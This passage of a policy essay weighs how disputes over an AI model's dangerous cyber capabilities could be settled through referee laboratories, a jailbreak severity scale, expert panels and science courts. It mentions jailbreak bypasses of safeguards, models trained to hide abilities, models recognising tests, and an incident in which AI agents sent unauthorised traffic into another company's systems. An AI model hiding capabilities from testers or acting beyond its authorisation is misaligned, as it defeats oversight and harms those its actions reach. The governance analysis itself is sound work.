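In this invented example, a developer and a government laboratory test a model on the same simulated cyberattack. Under the rule, a model that succeeds in more than 30% of attempts needs extra safeguards. The developer records 8 successes in 50 attempts (16%), and the government laboratory records 19 in 50 (38%).

The usual way to check whether chance explains the gap is to pool the results, giving 27 successes in 100, and divide the difference by its standard error:

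z = (0.38 − 0.16) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.5

The two laboratories' tests almost certainly differed in some way that matters. Their results are 22 percentage points apart, and a gap that large would turn up only a little more than 1% of the time if they were running the same test. It also exceeds the critical difference given by the Codex formula, which is about 16 points.

The government still hasn't proved that the model is over the 30% threshold, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 52%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% would do at least this well about one time in seven. The developer's interval runs from about 8% to 29%, which puts the model under the threshold, but only with the developer's prompts, tools and budget.

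The model therefore stays as it is if the government must prove its case, but the developer loses if it must show that the model is safe in the government's test. Under the oil standard's method with a criticality of 5%, a laboratory running 50 attempts would pass the model only if it scored below about 19%. With a criticality of 95%, the model would pass with any score up to about 41%, including the government's own result of 38%.

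A referee could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by running more attempts. If it used the government's set-up and got 57 successes in 150 attempts, again 38%, the interval would narrow to about 31% to 46% and exclude the threshold. At the roughly $10 a run that UK AISI has reported for long cyber tests, the 150 attempts would cost about $1,500.

Extra attempts don give the referee no reason to use the government's set-up. With the developer's prompts and tools, it would probably find about 16% and confirm the developer's result instead of the government's. It could truthfully tell both sides that they were right. Averaging would be worse, because the mean of 16% and 38% is 27%, which is under the threshold and isn't the result of any test.

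Before hiring a referee, each side could run the other's set-up. If the developer also gets about 38% with the government's prompts, the result reproduces and the dispute is about elicitation. The two sides would then have to decide whether a realistic attacker would work as hard as the government's testers did. If the developer still gets 16%, the model version, scoring or computing environment probably differs, and the two sides should be able to find the difference by comparing logs. This exchange would take days, and a referee would then know exactly what was left to decide.

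### What AI has in place of a sealed jar

The law specifies how to test a bowl, and the bowls in the Government Chemist's review failed that test. The referee filled each one with 3% acetic acid, held it at 70°C for two hours, and repeated this twice with fresh acid. The bowls failed because the amount of formaldehyde they released increased from one round to the next, which the law does not allow. Nobody could object that a more skilled chemist would have extracted more formaldehyde, because the regulations define the result by the procedure.

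Elicitation has no fixed protocol like this. Regulators could create one by specifying the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget, and two laboratories that followed it should get similar results. But those results could be misleading, because AI models, unlike a food manufacturer's bowl, face attackers who would be free to use better methods than the official ones, and developers would know exactly which test their model had to pass. The best compromise may be a fixed minimum set of tests that every laboratory must run, plus an open-ended search. A capability found in the search would count if another laboratory could reproduce it from the recorded steps, while a failure to find anything would count for much less.

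Products can also change during a dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier during the June dispute, so a referee who tested Fable 5 in July would have found that Amazon's bypass almost never worked. That result would have been useful, but it would not have shown who was right on June 12. The equivalent of a sealed sample is a frozen copy of the whole product, including the model's parameters, filters, hidden instructions and surrounding software. The developer would have to save all of these when it releases the model, because it can't know which version someone will dispute.

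In some ways a frozen model is a better sample than food, because it doesn't rot and anyone who holds it can make a perfect copy. In the propiconazole case the referee had so little rice that it could test only two batches. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland lists many products that inspectors can't usefully retest, such as fish whose histamine rises in storage and food with unevenly spread chopped peanuts. A model has none of these problems, although its answers vary from one run to the next.

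Custody is harder because a copy of an advanced model's parameters is worth a great deal of money and, without safeguards, may be dangerous. Under the Irish guidance, official laboratories keep control of samples that are too risky to give to the business, such as possible bioterrorism agents, and a second official test can still go ahead. Under a similar rule for AI, the frozen model might stay on the developer's secure servers, where the referee would run it. Everyone could record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The referee could then check that it was testing the disputed version without taking a copy away.

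There may also be no one qualified to do the retest. Irish inspectors can refuse a second analysis if no other official laboratory in Europe has the necessary expertise. UK AISI is one of very few outside laboratories with the experience to retest an American model's cyber abilities, and it may have to wait until US testers have finished with a new model.

### A scale for jailbreaks

A retest can confirm that a jailbreak works but doesn't measure how serious it is. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale has five bands: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

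Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for work at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
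- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level. Scorers can't lower that level, but they can raise it if they think it understates the danger, for instance because a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon.

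Anthropic illustrates capability gain with hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when the flaw became public and the example assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what rival models and tools already offer makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it gives developers a reason to delay. The gain shrinks as those alternatives improve, so a finding that was serious when the government made it may be trivial by the time a referee rules. An adjudicator would have to set a date for the comparison, and the date of the disputed decision seems fairest.

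### Who chooses the baseline

The scale would have made the June dispute easier to follow. If the bypass gave users only what weaker models could also produce, as Anthropic maintains, its capability gain is zero and it rates CJS-0. If it unlocked everything Mythos could do, as officials reportedly believed, it would score near the top for both capability gain and breadth. Each side would have had to say which scores it disputed and give evidence for its own.

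But the rule that stops scoring at zero favours Anthropic's framing of the question. If the output in a report is harmless, scorers may never ask what else the same technique could produce. It is also unclear whether the power to raise a level applies once scoring has stopped. A better rule would let a jailbreak score zero only after testers had seriously tried to get worse output from it.

The baseline is open to argument. The draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Anthropic had already said in June that these would include weaker AI models. Suppose two companies sell equally powerful models, and similar jailbreaks defeat the safeguards on both. Each company could argue that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because the other's model is also available. Both jailbreaks would then score zero, even though attackers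 could use two dangerous systems. The scale needs a rule that a rival's model counts only for what it will do with its safeguards working.

How well the scale measures risk also depends on the attacker. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work gets no points for discoverability, which is reasonable if the concern is ordinary criminals. But a foreign intelligence service has the time and the specialists, so a scale that adds up all four axes would tend to understate the risk that Lutnick's letter cited. Publishing the details of a jailbreak so that outsiders can check its score would also raise that score, because the jailbreak would become easier to discover.

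Anthropic drafted the scale, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate jailbreaks of these companies' own AI models. The partners' interests sometimes differ, as Amazon's part in the June dispute showed, but they all have reason to prefer a scale that rates most findings as minor. Food and oil standards also depend on industry expertise, but those industries usually include both buyers and sellers, and a seller who weakens a test may be the buyer next time. AI developers, by contrast, never trade places with a government that has to deal with an attack.

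However, some features of the draft work against the companies' interests. A developer can't use its discretion to lower a high score. Anthropic applies the same idea of gain to Fable 5's filters, which it says aim to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find flaws that those models can find. A company that lowered a score by exaggerating what rival models could do would be admitting that it had set its filters in the wrong place. Anthropic has also asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. The draft is a decent start on a common vocabulary, but it would be a poor basis for a ruling as long as a party to the case could choose the baseline and do the scoring, and it doesn't assign the scoring to anyone else.

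### Disagreements over software flaws

Security researchers already rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but this shared scale hasn't ended disagreements about severity. Software vendors often score flaws in their own products, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database has often published a different score for the same flaw.

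In 2023 the database gave a score of 9.8, or "critical", to an old bug in curl, a program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. Curl's lead developer objected publicly that the bug was harmless and not a security flaw. The database then cut the score to 3.3, or "low". Both scores came from the same published formula, so the formula had not prevented the mistake, but it did make the mistake easier to find because anyone could see which inputs had produced the score.

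In the curl case, the database's operators corrected the score themselves after a complaint, without a ruling from a neutral body. That was good enough because a CVSS score doesn't take a product off the market, although it can make thousands of administrators rush to install a patch. A government that used a jailbreak score as grounds for withdrawing a model would need a stronger check than the scorer's willingness to reconsider.

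The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay constant, so Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10. Separate measures cover how far attackers are exploiting a flaw and how much it matters to a particular organisation. The CJS draft instead combines a jailbreak's power with a comparison to other tools on the market. Scoring these separately would let a referee rule on what the model did, and the comparison could be updated as the market changes.

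### What a standards body could settle

A standards body is best at settling what both sides can agree on before a dispute. ISO makes its committees responsible for naming a referee method wherever a specification allows more than one test. An AI standard could similarly specify which records a tester must keep, how to report uncertainty, which parts of a product to freeze, and what counts as an existing tool. It could also define a severity scale and require everyone to state in advance how critical a threshold is.

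A referee laboratory could also help decide who is competent to test. European food law relies heavily on accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a laboratory is competent to use particular methods. A European Commission notice on EUR-Lex calls accreditation audits the main way to keep official laboratories up to standard, and authorities can withdraw a laboratory's official status if it fails to fix problems. For new or very unusual tests, authorities can use a laboratory without that status if they first show that no suitable official one exists. Dangerous-capability testing would fall under an exception like this for some time.

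Accreditation is easiest when there is a fixed method to check a laboratory against. For elicitation, a practical test of skill would be more informative. Organisers could train a model to hide a known ability, send the model to several laboratories, and see which ones found the ability. Food and fuel laboratories do something similar when they test portions of the same batch and compare results. A laboratory that kept missing hidden abilities would not be a credible referee, and a developer could reasonably reject it.

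Standards bodies are slow, however. ISO published the previous edition of its oil standard in 2017 and circulated the draft replacement in 2025. That pace is acceptable for petrol, but a list of cyber tasks would be obsolete before the committee finished commenting on it. It would be wiser to standardise record-keeping and statistics, which change slowly, and let testing laboratories update the tasks.

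Even a perfect standard would not establish whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. ISO and Codex do not test disputed shipments of petrol or rice themselves. Their standards can describe how to choose a laboratory and how to use its result, but the parties must first agree to be bound by that result, or a legislature must make it binding. Codex makes the parties' agreement a condition of using its procedure. Without such an agreement or law, the government or the developer could ignore the referee's report.

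## Neutral expert panels

After a referee laboratory confirms a result, someone still has to weigh all the evidence to decide whether the elicitation was adequate and how large the capability gain is. One option is to appoint a few independent experts to do this.

American federal judges can appoint experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, at a party's request or on their own initiative. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in proportions the judge sets. Each side can still call its own experts, and the judge may tell the jury which expert the court chose. The appointed expert is only a witness, so neither the judge nor the jury has to accept the expert's conclusion.

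### Why judges seldom appoint experts

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed all 537 active federal district judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under the rule, just over half of them only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could help in at least some cases.

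The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Some gave more than one reason:

- 50 thought that few cases needed such extraordinary help
- 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own evidence
- 14 mentioned the difficulty of finding someone neutral
- 14 mentioned the problem of paying the expert
- 13 said judges often noticed the need too late
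- 11 said judges were unfamiliar with the procedure

Some of this reluctance comes from the weight an appointed expert carries. Cecil and Willging found that the expert's testimony or report strongly influenced the outcome, and one judge told them, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." A federal appeals court later upheld an appointment, but Judge Randall Rader was troubled by the idea of telling jurors that an expert was neutral, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts*. Two decades after the survey, Sidak's *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013) still described such appointments as rare. Sidak had recently served as a court's economic expert.

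One case from the survey resembles the problem with AI models. A judge had to decide whether a school for disabled children could be built on a site that opponents said was on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on each side contradicted each other. The judge could have ruled that the opponents had failed to prove their case, but the defendants had denied them access to the testing that might have proved it. He reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered them, and when they ruled out the danger, he allowed construction to go ahead.

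When a developer withholds the version of its model without safeguards, the government is in the same position as the school's opponents. A panel would not help much if it could only read what the two sides had already produced. It would need the power to order a test, such as the experiment Mowshowitz proposed with Fable 5.

### Choosing four scientists

The best-documented panel comes from lawsuits over silicone-gel breast implants. Many thousands of women said their implants had caused lupus and other connective-tissue and immune-system diseases. The federal courts sent the pretrial work to one judge, Sam Pointer of Alabama, whose docket eventually exceeded 27,000 cases. Hooper, Cecil and Willging followed his experiment with the panel for the Federal Judicial Center, attending hearings and interviewing the people involved (*Neutral Science Panels*, 2001).

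In 1994 one of the defendants suggested a national panel, but Pointer declined because he expected it to be expensive and thought the science was changing too fast. Two years later the plaintiffs asked for one because they feared that other judges would appoint local experts and throw out their evidence, and they trusted Pointer to be fair. The defendants objected. In his order of May 30, 1996, Pointer wondered whether they were "mimicking Br'er Rabbit", who begged not to be thrown into the briar patch where he wanted to go. Both sides' support for neutral experts seems to have depended on which judge would oversee them. A developer and a government would probably behave the same way, which is a good reason to settle how experts are appointed before there is a dispute.

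Pointer left the search to a selection panel of six: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three physicians. They spoke by telephone to hundreds of scientists over six months. For each specialty they nominated one person, and Pointer accepted all four:

- Betty Diamond, immunology
- Barbara Hulka, epidemiology
- Nancy Kerkvliet, toxicology
- Peter Tugwell, rheumatology

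Every expert who served had declined at least once. The selection panel had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the experts served for well over two years.

Screening for conflicts of interest was the hardest part of the selection panel's work and took about half its time. The panel's questionnaire covered investments, research grants, consulting, public statements, and the interests of family members and close colleagues. The written form turned up conflicts that conversation had missed. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then declined to sign the form after revealing that a defendant had paid a five-figure sum for testimony six months earlier.

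The selection panel also excluded anyone who had done research on the implants, reasoning that they had already taken a position. This made the experts look more neutral but meant they had to learn the subject. In Oregon, where Judge Robert Jones was appointing his own advisers for about 70 of the cases, a prominent rheumatologist had written in a newspaper that implants did not cause connective tissue disease. Most of the state's other rheumatologists disqualified themselves by endorsing the article, so Jones had to find a rheumatologist in Washington State.

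### What the panel could consider

Pointer showed both sides a draft of the questions before finalising them. He asked how far existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants caused or worsened certain conditions, and he limited the list to about 25 symptoms. He also asked whether other qualified people could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The experts were not to examine patients, do new research or consider local injuries such as disfigurement, so a finding in the manufacturers' favour would not resolve claims over those injuries.

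The parties sent the panel more than 2,000 documents. At Pointer's urging, each side listed the 40 articles it considered most important for each panelist. The panelists also ran their own searches, which rarely found anything the parties hadn't already supplied but made them more confident that they had seen everything. They also questioned the parties' experts at two conferences. A defence lawyer thought that, in front of their scientific peers, those experts admitted things they would not normally have admitted to opposing lawyers.

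In November 1998 the panel reported that it had found no scientific basis, in the research then available, for the claim that implants caused connective tissue disease or immune dysfunction. The panel left open the possibility that future studies would find a link, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reached much the same conclusion in 1999. *The Future of Breast Implant Litigation May Be a Bust* (1999), a commentary from the National Center for Public Policy Research, an advocacy group hostile to the lawsuits, summarises the Institute's finding as that implants "cannot be shown to cause connective tissue diseases". Hooper and colleagues also call the panel's findings consistent with later independent reviews. The agreement is reassuring, but the Institute's review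 was not a completely fresh check, because its volume includes a review of the panel's own report.

### Questioning the experts

Because the four experts were witnesses, the lawyers could question them under oath. Pointer presided over a first round in February 1999, in which each side had up to three hours with each expert and questions were submitted in advance. Videotaped testimony followed in April and took eight days. The tapes were meant for trial courts across the country to play instead of calling the experts again.

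The experts were unprepared for this, and some had thought that their report was the final product. The plaintiffs asked for their notes, drafts and messages to one another. Pointer ruled that no general privilege protected these materials, though he limited what the lawyers could see. One of the panel's own lawyers warned him that "this will be probably the last time we ever see scientists as panelists". But all four panelists said they would consider serving again, though perhaps under different conditions.

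The questioning also exposed a conflict that the screening had missed. One panel member had raised money from manufacturers for a professional conference unrelated to implants. The member had disclosed $5,000 from one defendant but not $500 from another, and also accepted $750 for attending a half-day conference. A biostatistician on the member's team was doing work funded by a defendant's foreign subsidiary. Days before the videotaped sessions, the plaintiffs asked Pointer to disqualify the member and withdraw the whole report.

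Pointer refused. He found the member's work unbiased, and he had deliberately allowed the experts to have contact with the companies on other subjects. But he let the plaintiffs' lawyers question the member about it at length on tape. His ruling seems right, because the sums were small compared with the billions at stake and most of the contacts came after the report was public. The story still did considerable damage, since it made national news and gave the losing side a reason to dismiss the panel's conclusions.

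Better administration could have prevented much of this. The questionnaire told experts to report any new conflicts to the selection panel, which had since disbanded, and nobody had screened the biostatistician. Pointer later said he should have given written instructions on conflicts and repeated them. He also thought he would have lost at least one of the four experts under a stricter rule.

### Three years or four months

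Judge Jones in Oregon used a much lighter procedure. He appointed four technical advisers to help him decide whether to admit the plaintiffs' scientific evidence. To find them, he relied on a medical school professor who was his first cousin. None of the lawyers objected to the cousin, but several complained that they had little or no say in choosing the advisers.

| | Judge Pointer's national panel | Judge Jones's advisers |
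|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 27,000 | About 70 |
| Time from first search to end of duties | Three years | About four months |
| Cost | About $940,000, plus at least $1.16 million for the panel's lawyers | About $76,000 |
| Questioning by the parties | Two rounds, one of them on videotape | One hearing, limited to the scientific basis of the reports |
| Form of the conclusions | One report with a chapter by each expert | Four separate reports |

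The national panel cost roughly $2.3 million, including about $165,000 for editing the tapes, or about $84 for each case on Pointer's docket. Jones's advisers cost about $1,100 for each of his. The panel cost more in total but less per case because so many lawsuits raised the same scientific question.

The national report had a large effect although it was not binding. Pointer told the researchers that cases kept settling at about the same rate, but for less money, because claims of systemic disease had lost their value. Federal judges cited the report, usually along with other evidence, when they excluded testimony that implants caused systemic disease. In one case a judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which then reached the opposite conclusion. The judge later overturned the $10 million judgment for lack of reliable scientific evidence. The videotapes, which were supposed to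 be the main product, were still not ready in March 2001, when most of the cases had settled.

A panel is harder to justify for a disputed finding about one AI model, because it would have to start again when the developer released a new version. Even the Oregon advisers took about six times as long as the Fable 5 dispute, which lasted eighteen days. A new panel would be better used on questions that come up with every model, such as how much effort testers should assume an attacker will make, or which existing tools should count in measuring capability gain. For urgent disputes, the experts would have to be in place already, with their conflicts of interest checked and their access arranged.

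### Who could sit on an AI panel

There seems to be no reliable count of the people who can judge whether testers have brought out a model's dangerous capabilities, or of how many of them AI companies have paid. Probably few have no ties at all. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside supervision of AI laboratories, concedes that people who can do this work "have often worked for a laboratory, or will". The European Commission found 60 experts for its scientific panel under rules that exclude developers' employees, but that panel covers many subjects, and some members may never have tried to break a model's safeguards.

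Pointer's questionnaire would disqualify or at least embarrass a large share of AI specialists. It covered research funds from any interested party, and work for companies that were not defendants but had a stake in the outcome. In a dispute over an Anthropic model, an expert would have to explain a grant from OpenAI as much as one from Anthropic. Former employees may still own shares, which matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to go public. One of Pointer's experts joked that many members of a 200-person faculty would lose their jobs without grants from drug or device companies.

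Public statements would rule out more people. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed the open letter against the Fable 5 order, which would have put them in the same position as Oregon's rheumatologists under the implant panel's rules. Leaving a company doesn't make someone neutral either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". He knows the work firsthand, but a developer would object to him as an adjudicator, and a government might object to someone who had left on good terms.

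Excluding everyone with a connection to either side would leave a panel of people who don't know how to test a model. A more workable rule would exclude anyone with a current financial interest or a stated view on the disputed finding, and require everyone else to publish their past ties. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recommend fixed terms and a cooling-off period before anyone moves between a supervisor's staff and a laboratory's.

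Choosing experts from related fields could enlarge the pool. The selection panel for the implant cases chose an expert who knew the epidemiology of breast cancer but had not reviewed the research on implants. Jones couldn't find a suitable toxicologist and used a biochemist instead. An AI panel could include statisticians, people who defend corporate networks, and biologists who know where novices fail in the laboratory. They could direct a technical team without writing every prompt themselves, provided someone also screened the team. One of Pointer's experts suggested keeping a list of people who had already passed the conflict checks, which would save months.

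A country could also recruit panellists from abroad. Tugwell worked in Ottawa, and apparently nobody objected. But in June, the licence requirement for foreign nationals would have allowed the Commerce Department to stop a Canadian panellist from examining the department's own claim about Fable 5.

Software might help the few available experts assess more material. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one company's method. Candidates first work through practice cases that test how carefully they reason. The experts' standards then guide an AI system that grades far more material than they could read. If experts still disagree after a larger group has discussed a case, the majority decides. The company has tested the method on the quality of AI news reporting, a very different subject from cyberattacks. An AI panel would also have to consider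 who made the grading model, because using one from the accused developer or its rival would create a conflict of interest much like the biostatistician's.

### Panels that review the evidence

Two international projects already bring experts together to assess AI risks, but neither settles disputes. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research across the field. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established.

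The UN panel came closer to examining a particular case when it published a brief on September 21 about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. This was a judgement about future risk, and the panel did not have to decide between OpenAI's account and a government's. It also has no power to make OpenAI or a government act on its conclusions.

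Reviews like these can still narrow a dispute. If both sides accept a published summary of how well models recognise tests, for example, an adjudicator doesn't have to hear the whole argument again. But the people who write the reviews may be poor candidates for a later panel. Pointer's questionnaire listed reviewing one's own work as an example of bias, and his selection panel avoided seeking nominations from professional societies that had taken a position on implants. A government that relied on a passage in the International AI Safety Report could hardly ask the people who wrote the passage to judge whether it was right.

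### A term sheet for an independent body

Rosenbacke and colleagues include a term sheet, dated October 2026, for a body that would judge AI companies in public. It would have five to seven members, with seats for people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No laboratory or fund it judges could have a seat. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member.

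A levy on participating laboratories and investors would fund the body, with no contributor providing more than 20% of the money. The body would need two years of funding before it published anything, so a company couldn't stop an unwelcome judgement by withholding its next payment. The organisation concerned would see each judgement before publication, and its reply would appear unchanged beside the judgement.

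These protections are sensible, but the body would not do the job the June dispute required. It would assess companies' answers to questions about control, such as who inside a laboratory can stop a model's release. A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone had used or tested, or an admission that nobody had. The body would not inspect models or certify them as safe. It could criticise Anthropic for not saying who had the power to withdraw Fable 5, but it could not find out whether Amazon's bypass was dangerous.

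The term sheet also doesn't specify who would choose the first members. Pointer could delegate that decision because both sides were already before his court, while a voluntary body has no one with the same authority. If the laboratories chose the members, governments would have little reason to trust them. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of the kind they propose.

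### Value choices in technical language

The most serious objection to expert panels is that they can make a choice about values look like a scientific finding. The implant panel did this in at least one respect, because Pointer told the experts to use the standard of proof customary in their own fields. Civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, whereas scientists usually want stronger evidence before they assert a cause. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that this was the wrong standard, and the complaint has merit, because the standard determines whether manufacturers or patients lose when the evidence is uncertain. The experts' findings might well have favoured the manufacturers under either standard, but in a closer case the instruction could have decided the outcome.

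Suppose a panel of AI experts thinks there is a 70% chance that a jailbreak gives attackers a meaningful advantage. Under the civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not", the panel would report that the jailbreak is dangerous. Under a stricter scientific standard, it would report that no danger has been established. Both conclusions would sound technical, but they would differ only because of the standard chosen. The panel should therefore report the 70% estimate and let policymakers decide how much risk is too much.

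The usual reply to the objection is that narrow questions and published dissents keep experts' own values out of their findings. Narrow questions do help. Asking a panel whether Fable 5 is too dangerous to release invites it to make policy. The panel could instead say whether, with a fixed budget and Amazon's bypass, testers using Fable 5 can exploit flaws that testers using GPT-5.5 cannot. But choosing GPT-5.5 as the comparison favours one side's idea of capability gain, so both sides should see the draft question, as the parties did in Pointer's court. If they can't agree on the comparison, the panel could answer both versions.

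Dissent is harder to guarantee. Pointer asked his panel about legitimate contrary opinions, but he had appointed only one expert in each field, so none had a colleague in the same field who could disagree. One of the four wished Pointer had appointed two from each discipline, which Hooper and colleagues thought might have doubled the cost. In Oregon the four advisers wrote separate reports, and the epidemiologist generally thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had used accepted reasoning and methods. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, on other grounds, but the separate reports let the plaintiffs' lawyers see that at least one adviser had partly agreed with them and criticise his ruling.

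## Adversary hearings and the science court experiments

In an adversary hearing, each side argues its case and attacks the other's, their experts have to answer each other, and someone else decides. A neutral panel does much of its work in private, and the two sides' own experts may never have to respond to one another. Courts use adversary hearings to test expert witnesses, but they also have to decide what the law requires. A science court would be an adversary hearing in which scientist-judges ruled only on the facts.

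### Kantrowitz's three rules

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the idea in the journal *Science* in 1967. Governments were making what he called "mixed decisions", part science and part politics or morals, and they often had to make them before scientists agreed. According to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, a legal history of the proposal, Kantrowitz distrusted committees of scientific advisers because their members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability. He wanted an institution with three rules:

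- Separate facts from values, so that the institution rules only on the scientific part of a decision.
- Separate judges from advocates, because people who argue for a position can't be objective about it.
- Publish the judgment, so that others can use it and hold the judges to account.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, devised a similar scheme a few years later. His retrospective, *The Science Court* (Mazur 1993), illustrates the first rule with nuclear power. Scientists might be able to decide whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they have no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

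Kantrowitz revised his plan in 1975. He added cross-examination, so that each advocate could expose weaknesses in the other's case, and a permanent group of distinguished people as judges. He never liked the name "science court", which caught on after a journalist used it in a mocking article in early 1976.

### The 1976 procedure

President Gerald Ford's administration put Kantrowitz in charge of a task force to work out the details. Its interim report, *Science Court Experiment* (1976), describes a public hearing that would work roughly like this:

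1. Organisers choose an issue that awaits a government decision. They invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, and select a "case manager" for each, much as an agency selects a contractor.
2. They appoint established scientists from neighbouring fields as judges, and a disinterested referee to run the proceedings.
3. Each case manager submits a numbered list of factual claims with supporting documents.
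4. The opposing case manager accepts or challenges each claim. The referee tries to settle the challenges, largely by getting the two sides to agree on wording.
5. The case managers argue about the remaining claims in front of the judges and cross-examine each other's experts.
6. The judges issue a written ruling. It lists the claims nobody challenged, gives findings on the challenged ones, and identifies those on which the evidence allows no finding.

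The ruling would contain no policy recommendations and would hold only until new evidence appeared (Kantrowitz, 1977, *Science Court Experiment*). It would also have no legal force. Mazur, a member of the task force, considers the list of agreed facts the group's most important addition to the plan, because the list would be useful even if no hearing followed.

About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who arrived as the proposal's best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one, and both presidential candidates had expressed support. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and the new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later complained that people in Washington said they supported new procedures but would not help create an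 institution they might be unable to control.

### Why Minnesota's science court never met

The best chance for a full trial of the science court came in western Minnesota, where two electricity cooperatives wanted to build a high-voltage line from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota. Farmers objected to the line crossing their land and feared it would harm their health. State officials held hearings, rejected the health claims and let construction go ahead, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s, some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). Opponents blocked surveyors and damaged equipment.

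Governor Rudy Perpich took up the dispute in January 1977. He brought in a mediator, and in March he suggested a science court to hear the health and safety questions. The Ford Foundation promised $5,440 to get it started. Botzek (1978), in *Chronology of Power Line Events*, a memorandum for the state senate, records how the plan fell apart:

- **September 30, 1977:** The state supreme court unanimously upholds the line's approval. Construction resumes in October.
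- **November 19:** Representatives of the opponents agree to a science court without insisting that construction stop.
- **November 30:** The cooperatives reject it and suggest that a state board appoint a scientific advisory committee instead.
- **December 19:** Perpich announces that the cooperatives have changed their minds.
- **December 20:** The opponents, meeting in the town of Lowry, refuse to take part unless construction stops.
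- **January 17, 1978:** The governor's office holds a meeting to begin choosing case managers. Neither side comes.

The cooperatives' first refusal is understandable. They had a permit and a unanimous court ruling, so a new hearing could have hurt them and offered little in return. The advisory committee they preferred would have spared them public cross-examination.

The opponents had a different problem, which was that the cooperatives might keep building during the hearing and finish the line before the judges ruled on its safety. Perpich told them that he had no power to halt the work. The magazine Rain reported in 1978 that the opponents also wanted the court to consider whether the region needed the electricity at all. A hearing on health would have left out that question, which was probably the more important one for many of the farmers.

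In late January the cooperatives promised to correct any hazard that turned up, even if that meant lowering the voltage or dismantling the line. By then, opponents had already taken apart one of the towers, and Perpich had authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to a single county.

Supporters of the science court blamed the timing, since the fight was years old before anyone proposed a hearing. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) concludes from the case that a science court could help with a narrow regulatory issue on which scientists disagree, but not once the dispute has reached the public. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was public from its first evening. The positions were reversed, though, because the government had already stopped the product. Anthropic would have wanted a quick hearing, and the officials would have had as little reason to attend as the cooperatives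 did in November.

### Mazur's exchange of letters

Mazur managed to test the early stages of the procedure in a similar conflict over 765-kilovolt lines in New York. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two researchers at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had argued at public hearings that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous. Four other experts had argued that they were not. The two sides had almost never communicated directly in three years. Mazur wrote to all six as a neutral referee and asked them to help list the facts in dispute.

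Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, reprint the list that the two critics first sent him. It made three claims:

1. The fields can cause biological effects in people.
2. Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any such likely effect is harmless.

Most of the other experts replied that these claims were too vague to test. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and "likely" had no clear criterion. Someone could refute the claim that fields can have effects only by proving that they can't have any.

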